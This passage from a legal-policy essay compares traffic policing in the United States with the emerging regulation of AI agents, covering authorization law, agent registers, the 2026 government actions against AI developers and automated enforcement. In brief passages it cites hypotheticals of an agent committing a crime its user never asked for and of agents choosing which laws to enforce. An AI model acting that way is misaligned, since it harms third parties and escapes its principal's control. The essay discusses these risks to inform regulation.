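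The third row matters more every year because many agents run on their makers' computers. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) points out that Dana cannot see where her agent runs, and that an act should not become a crime because the software moved from her laptop to a data centre. Wu proposes that courts ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If the task was Dana's, the agent's maker should have whatever permission she has. If the maker used her login for its own purposes, such as collecting data on the shop's prices, the maker should lose that protection.

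This rule is better than one based on a server's location, but the pharmacy never sees Dana's instructions, so it would have to infer the agent's purpose from the requests it received. Wu replies that a shop can examine those requests and get the rest through a lawsuit, which is realistic for Amazon but less so for a small pharmacy.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, warns that if contracts can bar people's software from any site, users could face legal trouble for failing to check the terms of every page they visit. But he also notes that Amazon had clearly stated it did not want the Assistant, and that website owners need some way to keep out hostile programs. Amazon has interests on both sides, since its own "Buy for Me" feature buys from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers.

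Websites have gentler ways to control agents than prosecution. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recommends application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept only certain requests from software. A shop could let agents search and buy through its API but not change a delivery address. The limit would apply to every agent, without a prosecutor deciding when to enforce it.

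Another approach is to build legal limits into the agents. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should refuse illegal instructions. The proposal would not require agents to obey every law, and it leaves open which laws should count beyond basic ones such as the core of criminal law. That caution is wise because Dana's agent would be nearly useless if it had to obey every rule on every website, and if its maker chose which rules mattered, the company would have much of the discretion that a patrolman has on the highway.

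### Orders to AI developers in 2026

Prosecutors have so far rarely used the Act against people who use agents. Officials have been much more active with the companies that develop the most capable AI models, although the Trump administration took office promising to leave the industry alone.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence. Just Security explains that the president could not create a licensing system without a statute.

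Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The government had barred foreigners from using one of them, Claude Fable 5, in what the Brennan Center (2026) calls a chaotic ban. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A company that does not know its users' nationalities can hardly obey such a ban without blocking everyone. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

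OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that federal officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not think such a process should "become the long-term default", but accepted it as the best way to reach a wider release.

By early August the administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details.

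In a separate dispute, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

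### The case for acting quickly

The government's best argument is that a dangerous model can do harm before anyone has written a rule about it. Federal agencies normally publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and answer them, which takes months or years, while AI companies release new models several times a year. Officials feared that the newest models would let attackers run automated campaigns against thousands of computer systems at once, when breaking into each system had previously required skilled people. Stolen passwords and copies of a model's output cannot be recalled, so there is good reason to examine a model before its release.

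Later events strengthened this argument. The Hugging Face breach in July came too late to have prompted the June orders, but it showed that accidents with advanced models could affect other companies. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute, concluded from such failures that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reports and government powers to investigate.

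The companies also do not reject government control outright. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes. Officials could add that publishing a list of forbidden capabilities would help attackers know what to look for, and that some of their evidence is secret.

### The case against unwritten rules

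Critics on both left and right object to the lack of a standard. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it an involuntary preapproval system. Lawfare also calls it a licensing system in practice. Axios' *AI+ Government* says the administration acts through "case-by-case interventions without clear rules".

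Without a published test, a developer cannot know beforehand which results would stop a release, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two companies alike. Transformer calls the action against Fable arbitrary and suspects that officials were punishing Anthropic for the military dispute more than responding to a danger. The California ruling makes the suspicion harder to dismiss, although it concerned the supply-chain designation and did not directly address the export controls.

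Judges have little power over many of these decisions. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on public notice and court review, leaving mainly constitutional claims. Government requests are even harder to challenge. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 by agreement, so there was no order for a court to strike down. Drivers who consent to a search have much the same difficulty challenging it.

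Unreviewed power also tempts officials to demand more from companies. The James Madison Institute warns that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, first for good purposes and later to restrict speech. Other critics worry about competition. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing protects established companies from newcomers, and RANE argues that the restrictions could help Chinese developers.

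The need for speed justifies letting officials act before a full hearing, but it is not a reason to withhold the general standard they apply or to prevent a judge from reviewing a decision afterwards, in secret if necessary. Courts already review emergency searches of homes after the fact.

Written rules would not remove official choice either. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, also covers American companies that offer AI systems there. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that lawmakers wrote it before agents were widely used and that it fits agents badly. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, companies have considerable freedom in how they comply, and the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. European officials will still have to decide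 which cases to pursue, but a company there can at least read the law and argue that it has complied.

### A few companies and millions of drivers

The control of AI differs from traffic policing most obviously in scale. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced models. They have lawyers, lobbyists and the attention of the press, and Anthropic won one of its two court cases over the supply-chain label. Few drivers have those advantages. Decisions about AI also come from senior officials in Washington, whom voters and Congress can blame, while on the roads thousands of patrolmen whom nobody is watching decide which drivers to stop.

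Because there are few AI companies, unequal treatment is also easier to notice among them than among drivers, who can rarely prove it. If the government takes one company's model off the market but leaves a rival's equally capable model on sale, the rest of the industry will know.

In another respect the companies are worse off than drivers, because they have no published limit to stay under. Drivers can read the traffic code, and those who stay under the speed limit and keep their lights working give the police fewer reasons to stop them.

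The clearest resemblance is to a pretext stop, because the government also had a choice of legal grounds. It labeled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and one designation survived after a judge had condemned the other as retaliation. But unlike the justices in *Whren*, that judge examined the government's motive, because the claim was about free speech, which drivers can seldom claim was violated.

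Controls on the few companies also affect their customers. When Anthropic withdrew its models, its customers lost access to them, though they had no part in the dispute and no practical way to contest it. If the government again bars foreigners from using a model, a developer that wants to keep its American customers will have to check users' identities and would then hold identity documents even for people who use the model only for help with email.

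## Where the comparison between cars and AI agents holds and fails

Ordinary drivers came under police supervision in stages. Cars killed people, so states wrote broad traffic codes and required identification for cars and drivers. Enforcing the codes brought drivers into routine contact with police, judges relaxed the rules for searching cars, and officials found new uses for the traffic stops and the records. Only some of these steps have a counterpart for AI agents.

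| Step | Cars in the United States | AI agents, December 2026 | Status for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | Road deaths rose from 36 in 1900 to 31,204 in 1930 | The Hugging Face breach, but no regular count of harms | Present, poorly measured |
| Broad code | Traffic rules that nearly every driver broke | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the Supreme Court has narrowed, and several bills | Partly in force |
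| Universal identifier | Number plates and driver licences | Estonia's agent code, American bills and a Chinese technical standard | Mostly proposed |
| Routine contact with officials | More than 20 million traffic stops a year | Users deal with companies and seldom with officials | Absent |
| Relaxed search rule | The car exception | No special rule for agents, though older rules give shop and bank records little protection | Absent as a special rule |
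| New uses | Drug searches, travel histories, immigration enforcement | Police use chat logs as evidence, but the registers are still plans | Begun for logs only |

Legislators have reacted to the danger much as they did to car accidents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler responded to the Hugging Face breach with a bill on security standards (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). They want national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). A July bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would make AI programs that crawl websites disclose their identity and purpose (MediaPost, *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots*, 2026). The June draft of Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act required every agent to be linked to its human operator's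 identity, according to a Taiwanese news report (蕃新聞, *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單*, 2026).

If Congress passed all these bills, many agents would have an identifier, but their users would still have no equivalent of the traffic code, which drivers break every day. Website terms could have served as an equivalent if the Supreme Court had not read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in *Van Buren*.

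### A search without a stop

An officer has to stop a car to learn much about the people in it, but an agent records its work as it goes, and an official can ask for that record without meeting the user. In *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination*, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson describes data from phones, watches and cars as "self-surveillance with few legal protections", which also fits an agent's log. Ferguson (2026) is concerned that police and prosecutors can use data against the person the device was meant to help.

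An official can search an AI agent's logs without stopping its user, which removes the risk of a shooting and keeps the official from judging her by her face or her car. But she also won't know that the search happened. Charles Reich could write about his police stops, and Eugene Weiner could take down an officer's badge number, because they were present. A reverse search would also let an official find people by what their agents did, such as ordering from a religious bookshop.

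With AI agents, companies do much of the policing that officers do on the road, but companies can police drivers too. Joh (2007), in *Discretionless Policing*, describes a Connecticut rental firm that made its own speeding rule, detected offences with a GPS device in each car, and charged customers $150 whenever they drove faster than 79 miles an hour for two minutes or longer.

AI companies could have similar discretion over most of a person's life. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, expect agents to become "universal intermediaries". A shopping site governs what its customers do on that site, but the company behind an agent could govern what its users do on every site. It could refuse a task or close an account without probable cause or a hearing. A company can also protect its users from officials, as Google did in *Chatrie* when it made the police request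 data on fewer people. Users could leave a company that treated them badly, while drivers cannot choose another police force, but Lazar and Cuéllar doubt that a competitive market in agents would last without deliberate support.

Cryptography gives legislators an option they did not have in 1901. An officer checking only whether someone may drive also sees the driver's name, address, date of birth and photograph. Dana's agent could show a shop a signed certificate that reveals only that it may spend $100. If shops accepted such certificates, they would have no list of names for officials to search later. But better designs do not replace older identifiers by themselves. Engineers developed certificates that change over time for cars' radio messages, yet every car still carries a permanent number plate.

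The timing of court rulings also favours agents. The Supreme Court created the car exception in 1925, while traffic policing was still taking shape, and police had decades to build on it. The Court decided *Chatrie*, which protects phone location records, before Congress had created any register of agents. But the White House's four-page recommendations for AI legislation, published in March 2026, never mention the Fourth Amendment, as The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) points out. They do address federal law overriding state AI laws. A broad override could prevent states from protecting people who use agents better than the Supreme Court requires, as Virginia has done for drivers.

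### Agents that choose their own methods

Unlike the cars of 1920, which went where their drivers steered them, an AI agent may choose a harmful method that its user never thought of. In *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), the law professor Noam Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction mentions no crime, and the user may not notice if the agent commits one. Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling someone who acts for you, such as monitoring and penalties, may fail with agents that work very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

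This is the best reason to regulate agents more strictly than cars, but it mostly supports rules for the companies that make them. Traffic codes held the driver responsible for a broken tail light, so a policeman could stop him for it and look into the car. A law on agents could hold the company responsible for faults, such as a shutdown control that doesn't work. An inspector would then have a reason to visit the company about a faulty agent, but the fault wouldn't justify reading Dana's log.

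Tracing an agent to its user would still matter when the user had ordered the harm or ought to pay for it.

### The cost of too little identification

Hadfield and colleagues warn that people harmed by untraceable agents "have no recourse". Anyone run down by a car without a license plate in 1900 had much the same problem. Anonymity could also endanger drivers. The officers in Tucson fired at the Bateses' car partly because they could not tell who was in it.

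Businesses that cannot identify one bad agent will probably restrict all of them. A shop that keeps losing money to fraud might block every agent or make each visitor prove that they are human, and either would burden thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. A code that let the shop exclude one dishonest customer would be milder, even though it would make agents easier to trace.

People harmed by an AI agent need less information than police usually want. A register of agents could work like the New Jersey office in *Kane* that accepted lawsuits on behalf of visiting drivers. It could pass a complaint to the principal and release the principal's name only if the principal ignored the complaint or a court ordered the release. Neither this register nor one open to the police would help anyone harmed by a criminal who never registered.

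### Tickets without officers

Joh argued that a machine that fined every offender might solve the problem of police discretion over drivers. Federal regulators had approved standards for short-range radio links between cars and roadside equipment, and she suggested that cars could use these links to report their own speeding, mechanical faults or expired registration. The first offence might bring a warning on the dashboard, and the second a ticket in the post. Officers would lose their most common excuses for a stop, and white and Black drivers would get the same ticket for the same offence.

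Joh thought the plan was constitutional, partly because judges had already held that regulation reduces the privacy drivers can expect. The reasoning that let police search Carney's motor home would therefore also allow a car to report its owner to the police.

A driver's chance of being stopped is *o* × *v* × *s*. Full automation would set *o* at 1, because the system would see everyone, and would make *s* the same for every driver. Only *v*, the driver's own conduct, would still vary, so a careful driver could avoid tickets by obeying the rules.

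Chicago has some evidence on how this works in practice. Levinson (2024), in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, describes a study that he co-wrote, which compared the people on each road with those whom cameras ticketed and police stopped:

| Roads where | Share of speed camera tickets | Share of police stops |
|---|---|---|
| Half of drivers are Black | Black drivers: about 54% | Black drivers: about 70% |
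| Half of drivers are white | White drivers: about half | White drivers: under 20% |

*The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* covers about 46 million trips, according to its abstract. The researchers estimated who was on each road from mobile phone GPS data, according to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. Because of this, and because cameras do not record a driver's race, the percentages are approximate. The gap between camera tickets and police stops is probably too wide for estimation errors to explain.

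The cameras still cost some neighbourhoods much more than others. ProPublica found that in 2020 households in majority-Black ZIP codes got tickets at more than three times the rate of households in majority-white areas. One reason was that Black and Latino workers were less likely to have jobs they could do from home during the pandemic. Sutton and Tilahun add in *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* that the location of cameras, the number of tickets and the structure of fines can reinforce inequality. These findings do not contradict the Chicago study, because officials decide which streets have cameras, even if each camera may treat everyone who passes it alike.

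### Who sets the machine

Officials also decide how far over the speed limit a driver must go to get a ticket. In March 2021 Chicago lowered the threshold for its speed cameras from 11 miles an hour over the limit to 6, and violations "skyrocketed", according to WBEZ (2024). Mayor Lori Lightfoot defended the change as a safety measure. ProPublica reported that the policy, with its $35 tickets, was expected to bring in $40 million to $45 million in a year. Fatal crashes fell from 165 in 2021 to 148 in 2023, but 2021 had been the worst recent year, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

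A patrolman who ignores a speeding car makes a choice about one driver, but Chicago's new setting applied to everyone who passed a camera. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith makes this point in his slides *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI*, writing that "centralization may be more significant than automation." Central decisions are also easier to challenge. Journalists could report the six-mile threshold and the city council could debate it, but hardly anyone outside a patrol car knows which drivers an officer lets go.

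Programmers can make similar decisions without anyone noticing. In an experiment covered by Robohub, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Greg Conti and John Nelson asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The programmers worked separately, using the same limits and the same record of an hour-long commute. Their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit, according to the Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*.

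Suppose a car records its speed once a second and spends ten minutes slightly over the limit. One program might issue 600 tickets, another might treat the whole stretch as one offence, and a third might allow a small margin and issue none. In the experiment, the car sometimes went over the limit on hills even though its cruise control was set correctly. If a legislature only sets the limit at 55 miles an hour, the programmer has to decide how to count offences and whether to allow a margin.

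*AI and Microdirectives*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney on the blog Schneier on Security, describes a future in which machines issue "microdirectives" for most laws. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett coined the word for an instruction that tells one person how to obey the law in one situation, such as the lawful speed on a particular street in the rain. That would have helped Californian drivers in 1915, who had to guess what speed was "reasonable and proper". An AI agent could receive such an instruction and obey it before its user knew about it.

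Schneier and Penney fear that people could not challenge these systems. Drivers accused of drunk driving have struggled, sometimes for years, to get access to breathalyser software. Copyright holders' programs already send enormous numbers of automatic notices, and recipients must remove the material or show that it is lawful. Penney's research also suggests that personal legal warnings make people less willing to speak and act freely.

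In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Kolt worries about "perfect enforcement", in which AI detects and punishes even the smallest offence. People could no longer disobey an unjust law in protest, and anyone who wanted to challenge it in court might face penalties before a judge heard the case. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company or an authoritarian government, could choose which laws it enforced. The agents themselves might one day decide which laws to enforce and against whom. Kolt also expects many agencies to build on the same few AI models, so one model's bias could affect all of them, whereas prejudices vary from one patrolman to another.

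Joh considered a milder objection, that people want a fair chance of getting away with small offences. She replied that wanting to escape the law does not justify escaping it. She is right about dangerous driving, especially since officers gave that chance most readily to drivers they thought respectable. Her answer is weaker for laws on speech or protest, where a government may be punishing people for opposing it.

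Automating only the detection of offences, and leaving the punishment to officials, would be worse. The law professor Matthew Tokson warns that widespread AI surveillance could give police probable cause to arrest almost anyone for something as minor as jaywalking. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), he adds that officials might use this to single out opponents or minorities. If legislators made it an offence to break a website's terms, software could flag every agent that had done so, and a prosecutor could then search the list for somebody he already distrusted. Under *Whren*, his motive would not matter for Fourth Amendment purposes. To reduce discretion, legislators would have to automate the penalty as well, or stop forbidding things that nearly everyone does.

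### Power as well as privacy

Judges in search cases mostly ask whether police invaded someone's privacy. Tokson wants them to read the Fourth Amendment as a protection against authoritarian government too, and to ask whether a system gives too few people too much power. In one of his examples, South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. The soldiers did not fire on the staff and legislators who blocked them, but automated forces would have followed orders.

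Under Tokson's approach, judges would assume that an AI surveillance system will spread and that officials will use it aggressively. The judge in Norfolk did nearly the opposite when he upheld the city's cameras because they did not yet follow drivers closely enough to be unlawful. Tokson's approach would limit a network before a city came to depend on it, but judges would have to rule on abuses that may never happen, and many will refuse.

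Tokson would let police search recorded camera footage without a warrant after someone reported a crime, if they kept to the people and places obviously involved. Legislators could limit such searches to serious crimes, and the software would not be allowed to generate crime reports itself. In a longer article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2025), he also asks judges to consider whether a human was involved in an enforcement decision and whether civilians oversaw the programme.

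These rules would suit a register of agents quite well. Police could ask about one agent after a fraud, but they could not scan the whole register every night for odd behaviour. The same rules would weaken the protection for the log of what Dana told her agent, since police probably already need a warrant for it.

Lazar and Cuéllar raise a related worry about officials. A president's orders have always passed through people who could object, delay or resign, but AI agents could replace them with a "perfectly obedient bureaucracy". Official discretion has sometimes protected the public, as when California's police chiefs gave drivers sixty days to learn a new code in 1919.

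Despite their concerns, the two think that, with proper safeguards, agents could help an elected government carry out what voters want and could watch for officials who abuse their positions. Such software might have flagged Christopher Goodson's repeated searches for the same woman's car long before he had made 700 of them, though someone in the department would still have had to act on the warning.

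### Which safeguards have worked

Purpose limits, which say what officials may use a record for, have worked poorly for cars. Illinois's law did not stop a federal agency from accessing the state's camera data, and the deputy in Tulsa reportedly gave a reason for his search that was not yet true. A limit is more likely to work if officials lose something by breaking it. Virginia's law on minor traffic stops, for example, keeps evidence out of court when police obtain it in violation of the law. A law on agent registers could do the same, so that a name obtained to settle a refund dispute could not be used to support a drug charge.

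If police needed a warrant to link an AI agent to a person's name, a judge would have to approve the search first. This would not necessarily keep searches rare, since the use of geofence warrants grew rapidly. But a warrant leaves a document that a defendant can challenge, as Chatrie did. The requirement would protect users better if each warrant had to name one agent and one incident, which would rule out reverse searches.

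Deletion dates are the safeguard that depends least on how officials behave later. New Hampshire deletes most plate readings within three minutes, so no officer can look up an ordinary driver's journeys from last month, whatever his reason. The limit must also deprive police of some evidence. A register of agents could not delete everything so quickly. The pharmacy in Dana's case found the false refund claims only after some weeks, and by then it needed the link between the code and its owner. The register could keep that link for a year or two but delete its record of each check within minutes. Officials could then look up who owned agent 7F3K, but not where it had been.

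Turning crimes into civil offences achieves little if the police still enforce them, as *Whren* showed. The evidence is better for taking enforcement away from police, and Chicago's cameras are the best-measured example. Over half of the city's police stops in 2023 were for problems with plates, registration or equipment, which Levinson thinks machines could handle too. Cameras also need limits. The Appeal argues that they should target only driving that causes crashes and that cities should avoid concentrating them in poor neighbourhoods.

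A civil regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the rules for AI agents. Its inspectors would not investigate drug crimes, but the law would also have to stop them from passing unrelated discoveries to the police. Otherwise the police could use the regulator's inspections to look for evidence of other crimes, much as they used traffic stops.

Published statistics have already changed traffic policing in Nashville, where police greatly reduced stops after researchers analysed the department's records. An agent register could publish how many queries each agency made, for which offences, and how many led to a charge. The queries that found nothing would be the most useful to count, because the innocent people searched rarely go to court.

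A safeguard that covers only one power may push police towards another. After a reform agreement in 2015, stop-and-frisk declined sharply in Chicago, while traffic stops rose from under 200,000 in 2016 to more than 570,000 in 2023. Levinson notes that the American Civil Liberties Union calls these traffic stops the "new stop-and-frisk". The timing does not prove that police replaced one with the other, but a similar shift could easily happen with agents. If police needed a warrant for the register and Dana's log, many investigators would start with the pharmacy's less protected records.
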